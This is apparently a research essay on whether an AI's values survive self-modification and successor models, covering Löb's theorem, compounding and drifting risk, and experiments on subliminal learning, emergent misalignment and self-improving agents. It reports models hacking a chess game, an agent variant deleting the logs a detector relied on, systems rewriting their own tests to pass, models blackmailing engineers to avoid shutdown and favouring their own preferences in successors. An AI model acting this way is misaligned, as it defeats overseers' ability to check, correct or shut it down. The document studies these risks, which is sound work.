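Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption, and much of the guarantee disappears. The agent in this paper can fall short of the best plan by a small amount *ε*. It also discounts the future, so a benefit one step later counts *γ* times as much, where *γ* is less than 1. If it can gain at most one unit per step, its total discounted gain is at most 1/(1 − *γ*).

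Suppose the agent's rewrites lead to a loss of *δ* at step *t*, as measured by someone living at that step. Seen from step 1, the loss is only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ*. An agent that can be wrong by *ε* at the start might therefore let the later loss grow as large as

*ε* / *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.1% of the maximum and reaches all of it after about 66 steps. The agent might choose a successor that works well for 66 steps and then never does anything useful again, because from the start this looks almost as good as the best option. Rare events cause a similar problem. A successor that fails completely in one case in a thousand costs this agent no more than *ε* on average.

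These are worst cases, and they assume that nobody corrects the agent and that it discounts the future. If the agent gave equal weight to every step over a fixed period, the loss at any later step would stay below *ε* by the same reasoning. But designers often have practical reasons for discounting, since planning for the distant future can take too much computation.

Some other errors don't grow at all. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent optimises perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to *ε* in every situation, it loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*). With the same numbers, that is 2% of the maximum, however often the agent rewrites itself. Slightly wrong beliefs have a similar effect, because the agent still acts sensibly on a nearly correct picture and avoids changes that look worse to it. This is encouraging if an AI's values are slightly wrong everywhere, as Grace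 expects of values learned from data, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose values are fine in most situations and terrible in a few.

### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

The realistic agent foresees what its modified self will do. An AI that designs a much more capable successor can't foresee its successor's behavior in detail, because if it could predict all those choices, it would already be as capable as the successor.

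The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they relied on the more abstract belief that the machine was trying to win and was reasoning effectively towards that end. They had good reason to believe this because they knew how it searched through possible games. "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning of this kind about a mind whose exact choices one can't predict. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on it, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion in line with human interests.

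Chess was a fairly easy case, because the programmers had written both the goal and the search method themselves. An AI acting in the world has many more ways to surprise its designers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe researchers who used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Simulating only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if a system's mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should work.

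### The Löb obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried using proof, the strictest kind of formal understanding. Their draft paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, describes agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They called such agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Let *T* be the formal system it uses for its proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and let □*φ* mean "*T* proves *φ*". The successor will use the same system and follow the same rule.

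The parent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action *b* only if □(*b* is safe). To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "*T* proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", whatever *b* turns out to be. So *T* has to prove, for every statement *φ* of this kind,

□*φ* → *φ*

The formula □*φ* → *φ* means that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true. Anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes this. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like *T* can prove □*φ* → *φ* only if it can prove *φ*.

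His proof uses a sentence *ψ* that means "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*". Kurt Gödel had shown how to write self-referring sentences like this in arithmetic. The argument then has four steps:

1. If *T* proves *ψ*, then it proves □*ψ* → *φ*, since that is what *ψ* means. It can also confirm that it has proved *ψ*, so it proves *φ*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
2. Suppose *T* also proves □*φ* → *φ*. Combining the two gives □*ψ* → *φ*.
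3. But □*ψ* → *φ* is what *ψ* means, so *T* has now proved *ψ*.
4. *T* can confirm that it has proved *ψ*, which gives □*ψ*. With the result of step 2, it proves *φ*.

These steps work whether or not *φ* is true, so a system that could prove its own reliability could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, and the parent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

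The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with the added assumption that everything *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>99</sub>, and so on until the chain ends at *T*<sub>0</sub> after 100 generations. Each agent would have to accept fewer mathematical assumptions than its parent, which is an odd requirement for an AI that is supposed to be improving, although it could still be faster and know more about the world.

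Löb's theorem shows only that an agent can't have this kind of certainty about a successor like itself. It doesn't show that safe self-improvement is impossible or that successors will go wrong. People trust arithmetic without a proof that it is sound, and they seem to be right to do so.

### Ways around the obstacle

One way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor less freedom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the difficulty arises because the parent must endorse every judgement its successor might make. If the successor only searches for proofs and the parent takes all the actions, the parent can check each proof as it arrives. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean that it can never change some parts of its code. But the parent then has to keep up with its successor, and much of the benefit of a more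 capable successor comes from letting it act alone.

*Working through a small tiling result* describes a less demanding approach. A program can achieve basic tiling by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, without proving safety directly. Someone outside the program who trusts the formal system can then take the last step and conclude that the program is safe. The post describes its solution as brittle.

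Too much trust in successors causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button some day, and any day will do. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. It trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and it doesn't need to act today. Every later version can reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

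Other researchers change the kind of reasoner. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes "modest" agents, which have good evidence for their beliefs and never hold contradictory ones, but don't always know whether they know something. This blocks Löb's argument, which requires that whenever *T* proves a statement, it can also prove that it has done so. The resulting logic models human reasoning more realistically and removes an obstacle to trusting a successor, though an agent would still need a reason to trust one.

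A probabilistic approach may be more promising. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not prefer to change its future choices. Good goals aren't enough, because the agent must also follow a decision rule it would not want to replace.

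An AI that rewrites itself can keep its goal and still replace its decision rule. In one example, a being that can predict people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it asks for $10. If the coin lands tails, it pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Given the chance before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself to pay after heads. Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless* agents, which choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

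Demski and colleagues' main theorem shows that, given five assumptions, one kind of updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only that its later choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. But one assumption requires it to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Another allows each modification to change the agent's response to only one situation, whereas building a new AI changes the responses to nearly all situations at once. They say that such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice.

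*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the first of these assumptions. In its argument, the agent can misjudge its later choices, but the errors add up without amplifying one another and shrink on average as the agent learns. This would be useful progress if the proofs hold, though the agent still changes only one response at a time.

A more general lesson from Demski and colleagues is that a good property rarely lasts in an AI's successors unless other properties last too. If an argument that an AI will stay honest relies on its decision rule and its way of forming beliefs, its successors have to keep those as well.

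### Systems that nobody can prove safe

A language model acts without first checking a proof, and its dispositions, including any goals it has, are spread across billions of numbers. A successor with a different design can't simply inherit those numbers, so it has to learn the dispositions again. Preserving the goals would be easy if they were written in a line of code, because computers copy files exactly and can detect a single changed character.

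A trained successor's values may depend more on its training data than on its code. In *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, Pope tentatively judges that it is riskier for an AI to improve its successor's training data than to improve the training algorithm. Current models get most of their behaviour from their data, and most improvements to algorithms so far seem to have had little effect on values. On this view, a successor with a new design might still resemble its parent quite closely if it were trained on the same data, but one with the same design might not if its parent had chosen new data for it.

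Proofs have become far easier to produce since 2013, as the machine-checked proofs of Signal's code show. But nobody knows how to state "this model cares about people" precisely enough to prove it, which limits how much easier proofs help. When a claim can be stated precisely, Löb's theorem causes little trouble. People can keep one small proof checker that never changes, and every new generation of AI can submit proofs about particular programs to it. The checker doesn't have to establish that the AI's reasoning is sound in general.

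The objection that nobody proves anything about real AI systems is a good reason to pay less attention to Löb's theorem itself, but it is still hard to justify handing control to a mind that one can't predict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a system diagnoses a limitation, proposes a change, evaluates it and puts it into effect. Confidence in the result comes from the evaluation, which can only test a sample of situations. In the most fully recursive systems, the AI can also revise the evaluation.

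### How small risks add up

Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals, independently of the others, and a failure is permanent. The chance that the goals survive *n* generations is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 90% after 10 generations, 37% after 100, and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

For a 95% chance of getting through 100 generations, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was this low, testers would need nearly 6,000 trial generations without a failure, and nobody is going to run that many. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a million changes. For the same 95% chance of success, each change could fail only about once in 20 million times, which helps explain why they wanted proofs.

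Nobody knows how many generations there will be. If improvement runs into physical limits after 20 large steps, a 99% success rate at each would give an 82% chance that all of them succeed. Breaking a large step into smaller ones helps only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises. Ten small steps with a 0.5% risk each carry a total risk of about 5%, which is better than one leap with a 10% risk, but at 1% each the total is almost 10%.

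If the redesigning never ends, any constant chance of failure makes failure certain eventually. Let *q*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance that generation *i* fails to preserve the goals, and assume that no single failure is certain. The goals have some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub> + … is finite. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the sum is 2% and the goals have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. If the chance is 1% divided by the generation's number, the sum grows without limit and the goals are certain to fail eventually, though they would still have an 87% chance of being intact after a million generations.

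It is hard to predict whether the chances would fall this way, because a more capable AI should be better at checking its successor, but the successor will also be harder to check. An AI could also stop building successors once they offered little further benefit, which would make the infinite sum irrelevant.

### When risks do not multiply

The 37% chance of getting through 100 generations assumes that each generation carries a separate 1% risk of failure. But the risk could instead be a single 1% chance that the training method used for every generation is flawed. A flawed method would fail at the first generation and a sound one would never fail, so the chance of getting through all 100 would be 99%. If half the risk is shared and half is separate for each generation, the chance is about 60%.

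Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect. Someone who thinks the failure rate per generation is equally likely to be zero or 2% expects a 1% risk at the first step. They should expect a 57% chance of reaching 100 generations without a failure, because there is a 50% chance that the rate is zero and nothing ever goes wrong. Multiplying the 99% chance of success at the first step by itself a hundred times is therefore too pessimistic.

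A shared flaw can still be very serious, because it lasts as long as the method does and may do far more harm in a powerful successor than in the weak model where it began. Later improvement won't necessarily remove it. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, successors inherited an instruction to skip a security check and kept writing insecure code even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

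### Drift and correction

Goals can also shift a little at a time, with no single step that counts as a failure. Let *x* measure how far a generation's values have moved from the original ones. Each generation removes a fraction *c* of the error it inherits and adds a new random error of typical size *σ*:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *c*)*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + new error

With no correction, the random errors partly cancel out, and the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 10*σ* after 100. If each generation removes a tenth of the inherited error, the typical distance levels off at *σ*/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3*σ*.

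The difference matters most for large errors. Suppose values become dangerous once they have moved more than 10*σ*, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of being in the dangerous range at the hundredth generation is about 32% without correction and roughly 1 in 75,000 with it. Even with correction, an endless chain would eventually reach that range, but it would probably take tens of thousands of generations.

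Errors that always go in the same direction are worse because they don't cancel out. For example, every round of training might slightly favour answers that please people over answers that are true. If each generation adds an error of *b*, the total reaches 100*b* after 100 generations without correction. With weak correction, the total levels off at 10*b*, but that remaining error is permanent.

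The model holds only if someone can find a tenth of the error. An AI that hid its faults could bring *c* close to zero, which is another reason to want successors to inherit corrigibility.

### A standard that does not move

Correction means bringing a successor's values back towards some standard, but the standard might also be drifting. Suppose it moves by a random amount of 0.1*σ* in each generation, a tenth as much as the values themselves. It will typically have moved by only *σ* after 100 generations, but by 10*σ* after 10,000. The gap between the AI and its standard would stay near 2.3*σ* throughout, so tests would keep showing no problem, even though after 10,000 generations the AI would have moved as far as it would have in 100 generations without correction.

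AI systems that revise their own tests make this a practical concern. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system changes its evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the new criteria measure something different. They cite a 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues that found only limited evidence of safety repairs across successor systems. Pu and colleagues call for independent evaluations that follow a system over many versions.

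All the obvious candidates for a fixed standard have drawbacks. A written constitution doesn't change, but each new model may interpret it differently. Developers could keep an early model unaltered and have it judge its successors, but it might not understand what a far more capable system was doing. A proof checker is fixed and reliable, but it covers only what people can state precisely. People are the natural judges, but their opinions change too, and an AI that talks to a billion people could help change them.

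Several standards with different weaknesses are probably better than one. If the constitution, the old model and a panel of people all drifted for unrelated reasons, growing disagreement between them would give a warning. This would work less well if the AI had helped train the old model and advise the panel.

### Moral progress and drift

A standard that never changes can also be a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried in 2010 about an AI stuck with the values of 1800, and there is no reason to think people have finished learning since. Everitt and colleagues describe how an AI could get stuck. If a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns what people value, the agent will see each coming change as a threat to its present goals and rewrite itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

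A possible solution is to keep the AI's goal fixed and let only its beliefs about what that goal requires change. Suppose an assistant's goal is to serve tea, and its owner plans to overwrite that goal tomorrow. The assistant has a reason to prevent this. If its goal is instead to serve whatever the owner wants, learning that she prefers coffee helps it meet that goal, so it has no reason to stop learning. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies this idea to humanity. The AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

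If an AI's goal were to do what people would want after thinking for longer, people would need to specify what counts as thinking for longer. If the definition included any change of mind that followed a conversation with the AI, the AI could satisfy its goal by talking people into wanting something easy to provide. A realistic agent would defend a goal based on a bad definition as firmly as any other bad goal.

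It is also hard to tell wise changes from drift by looking only at the result. Later generations will nearly always approve of their own values, including those they acquired by accident, so their approval is poor evidence that a change was wise. How the change came about is more informative. For example, one successor might start protecting fish because its ancestors cared about suffering and it has learned that fish feel pain. Another might stop caring about suffering because nobody tested for it for several generations. The first change follows from the old values and a new fact, while the second has no reason behind it.

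Developers could test for this by showing the parent model the successor's evidence and arguments and seeing whether it comes to agree. The parent would probably accept the argument about fish, but in the other case there would be no argument to show it. Much of the case against slavery would have passed a test like this in 1800, because it appealed to beliefs about cruelty and liberty that many of slavery's defenders claimed to hold.

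The test can fail because a very persuasive successor might convince its parent of something false, or because a parent might reject a sound argument that was too hard to follow. Some moral changes may also go beyond anything the old values implied. Philosophers who believe in moral facts can call such a change progress if it comes closer to those facts. Others would say that calling it progress only expresses approval from our current standpoint, which would make it matter even more who gets to approve.

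A cautious rule would let an AI's values change only slowly, with the agreement of both people and earlier models, and would keep each change reversible for as long as possible. The rule would delay some improvements, but a good change rejected today can be adopted later, whereas a bad one might remove the people or the dispositions needed to undo it.

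## What do experiments show about values passing from one model to the next?

No experiment has followed a long chain of AI systems, each designing a more capable successor. The nearest experiments cover parts of that process. Some train a new model on an older model's output, either once or up to twenty times in a row. Others let a system rewrite its own answers or code without changing the underlying model. A third group measures how far the effects of a single round of training spread.

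Among the self-improving systems that Pu and colleagues compare, one made 15 edits to itself, one went through two rounds of retraining, and one ran for 100 steps of search. These units aren't comparable. Researchers have also paid more attention to whether such systems get better at their tasks than to whether they stay within the limits their builders set.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

AI companies often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and threw out any output that wasn't purely numerical. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than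 before. The trait didn't transfer when the student started from a different model, for example when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. On any given text, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's is

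Δ · *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that transfer can still happen without the guarantee. They trained tens of thousands of small student models on number lists from teachers that liked a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on lists from an ordinary model. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control was, and the typical rise in their probability of naming it.

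| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the difference by treating the trait as a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. Part of that shift is specific to each model, so the shift carries over less reliably to a different one.

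Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested some traits more worrying than a simple liking for owls. They steered a teacher into cheating at a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on the teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating. In another test, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did this for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

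The French result is more troubling for successors, because ordinary tests could easily miss a behaviour that needs a trigger. But the students never matched their teachers. In the chess experiment they also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), which carry much more information than the numbers alone. Developers do often train smaller models on a larger model's probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher could pass on substantial misalignment this way even when a different model had written the text.

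Subliminal learning may be quite fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Wolves came up in 50.4% of one student model's answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without the prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a very small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

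It is also unclear whether the students in these experiments acquire values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls and its student starts naming owls, the student may have picked up the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. Similarly, a student could pick up the concept of honesty from its teacher without becoming honest.

### Ten generations and twenty cycles

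In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far to a chain of successors. They gave three copies of a fairly small Qwen model a liking for owls and had each one write 30,000 lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the purely numerical lists, had that copy write the lists for the next, and continued for ten generations. At each stage they asked the model 20 questions that required it to choose an animal.

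The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the large first drop, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average, and more slowly towards the end.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but its internal activity had still shifted in the direction of the teachers' on every question. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the prompt. Someone who tested only the tenth generation's behaviour without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

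These results come from one harmless preference in one model. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical teacher might pass on less. In one way, the experiment understates how well good values could be passed on, since developers would train for honesty directly rather than rely on number lists. It is a better guide to traits that nobody knows are there. Those seem to fade if each generation starts again from the same original model, but ten generations are too few to tell whether they disappear completely.

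Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked traits that models express openly. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a kind of mystical bliss. In each cycle, they then trained the original model on text written by the previous cycle's model. Another AI model scored the strength of the trait out of 100. Bliss stayed at about the same level for at least 20 cycles when there was enough training data, but traits usually faded when there was less.

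Traits rarely grew stronger. Among 270 runs with free-form documents, only 12 showed a rise of 15 points or more. Growth was very sensitive to the amount of data. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but nearly disappeared with 26. Models whose traits did grow generally became less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis, which a developer would probably notice.

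Roe and colleagues got a much worse result from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. In each cycle they rewarded the latest model's answers over the original model's and kept training the same weights. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly vanished when they restarted every cycle from the original model, which kept shifts from accumulating in the weights. They assumed, unrealistically, that users always prefer the newest model's answers. But a developer who keeps updating one model to suit its users' ratings is closer to this case than to the experiments with reassuring results.

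There is less evidence from commercial models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive releases in the GPT (GPT-2 to GPT-5), Qwen and Llama families and finds that their measured values have become more concentrated. Newer models may therefore have more definite values than older ones, but the finding doesn't show that the values are good or that one model passed them to the next. The people who trained each release could have produced the same pattern.

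### What models choose for a successor

In all of these experiments, people decided how to train the next model. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked what models would choose if the decision were theirs. In their main scenario, a model has built a more capable successor and can make the successor a continuation of itself, have it put the parent model's instructions first, or have it follow the operator, meaning the people in charge. Five openly available models chose the operator 96% of the time on average.

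Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running program, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences now chose the operator only 41–46% of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of answers. Versions that identified with their weights or the running program, which a successor can't share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

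Omohundro argued that an AI will try to pass on its goals, and results from the untrained models partly support this. In another scenario, Hao and Ho asked them whether a successor should keep their current preferences or get different ones, and they chose to keep their own about 98% of the time. In the main scenario they still put the operator in charge, probably because their developers had already trained them to defer to people. Worryingly, it took little to weaken that deference. A developer could plausibly write similar statements about a model's identity into its training data without seeing them as a safety matter.

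The models answered only multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and a model that chooses "continuation" from a list might not do anything to bring it about. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

### Systems that improve themselves

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift while a model improves its own work. In this March 2026 study, a small Qwen model answered 189 questions on programming, mathematics and factual accuracy, and then revised each answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, a Goal Drift Index compared the new answer with the first one:

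drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" here means the statistical pattern of recent answers. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a danger threshold of 0.44 using 18 tasks that ran for three cycles each. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in factual accuracy. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. All 170 violations of the study's rules were in the factual answers, and most involved made-up information.

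The low drift is less reassuring than it looks because the procedure stopped whenever drift passed the threshold, which itself helped keep the average low. Sahoo and colleagues also never ran the same loop without their safeguards for comparison. They give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in answers, not in values. It could show a lot of drift when a model corrects a badly wrong answer, but might show very little when a model begins to deceive people in its usual style. The model also improved its answers by following new prompts, without any retraining, so the study provides little evidence about what a retrained successor would inherit.

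The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and changes its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Jenny Zhang and others dropped the proof requirement in their 2025 version, which makes variants of a coding agent, tests them on programming problems, and keeps an archive of working ones to build on. Its score on a standard set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, as did parts of the search procedure.

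Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which testing failed. The task was to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. A hidden detector searched the agent's logs for invented results, but one variant removed the logging that the detector needed without fixing the behaviour.

Better tests can catch more of these changes. Pu and colleagues describe a project that searched for tests that could detect altered behaviour in a coding agent. Its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the software's ordinary tests, but still missed about two in five. They wrongly rejected only 4.0% of harmless revisions.

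Another experiment in the same survey illustrates the danger of letting a system revise its own tests. When researchers removed the fixed reference points for judging written reports, the revised measure passed almost everything, while a separate score for the system's skills went up.

### How far training spreads

A successor will face situations that nobody trained it for, so it matters how widely the effects of training on a few examples spread. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes praised the idea of enslaving people or gave dangerous advice, on subjects unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions. When the researchers changed the training prompts to say that the flawed code was for a security class, the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that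 the model had learned something about the kind of character who secretly writes insecure code.

The effect, called *emergent misalignment*, can also arise without anyone planting bad examples. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during realistic training. It also became misaligned in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this other misalignment, even though the model still cheated. To use this defence, developers have to know in advance which bad behaviour the model might learn.

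Good behaviour can also spread. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of its training text. This cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on thousands of two-option questions, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions that the documents had not covered.

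One of the study's questions asks a model designing its successor whether to give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The study itself also involved a kind of inheritance, because other AI models wrote the roughly 15 million added documents.

Documents about AI behaving badly had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and made no difference on the second. The benefit of documents about AI behaving well partly survived later training as an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on those documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

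These are impressive results for such a simple change, though the models were far weaker than current ones and only chose between two written options, without acting on them. Training each model from scratch was expensive, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much chance affected the results. They also found that the good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, so one careless round of later training may undo the benefit.

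In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with much more capable models. In earlier tests, AI models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar scenarios improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas cut the misbehaviour to about zero, even though the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma of its own. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI also helped.

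Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to work much better than training it on good behaviour alone. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand account, reports that training on good responses alone cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same responses cut it to 3%. It also reports that training on a set of advice data worked as well as training on a set of test-like scenarios about 28 times as large.

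Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a written specification of how they should behave, before the usual training on examples. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had read about different specifications. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass values on deliberately, because a written specification is easy to copy from one generation of models to the next. But it also means that training a new model on the old model's examples doesn't guarantee that it will have the old model's values.

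In a December 2026 note on his interpretability team's priorities, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some methods generalise much better than others. But Lindsey was writing seven months later and could see how those methods were working in practice, so his judgement should lower confidence that the problem is nearly solved.

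### How reliable current models are

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests in early December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The two worst were Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. So one company can have two models on the market that cheat at very different rates, although Google's two probably differ in more than their safety training.

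These figures are the wrong inputs for calculating how small risks add up over generations. A rate of 4.1% means that the model cheats in about one run in 25. It doesn't measure the chance that the model has bad values or will pass them on. A successor might cheat more or less than its parent, depending on how people train it. The scenarios also tempt models to cheat, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower.

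The figures matter for a model that helps to build its successor because the work involves many separate tasks. If a model had a 4.1% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, it would have about a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 0.8%, the chance would still be about 55%. Most cheating of this kind would only waste time, but faking the result of a safety test could also corrupt the successor's values.

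### When AI does the alignment research

AI systems already do part of the research meant to keep their successors safe. For example, Hao and Ho tested whether models favour themselves when building successors, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 helped to design the test scenarios and write the code. Claude Opus models wrote and reviewed the training dialogues, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash read the answers.

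People could check much of this work. Hao and Ho compared DeepSeek's readings with two sets of rules that people had corrected by hand, and the readings agreed with the rules on more than 99% of decisions. They also published every scenario word for word. Vo and colleagues had one person and seven AI models check whether 340 answers really expressed a liking for owls. The person agreed with the automatic screen every time, and a majority of the AI models agreed with it on all but one answer.

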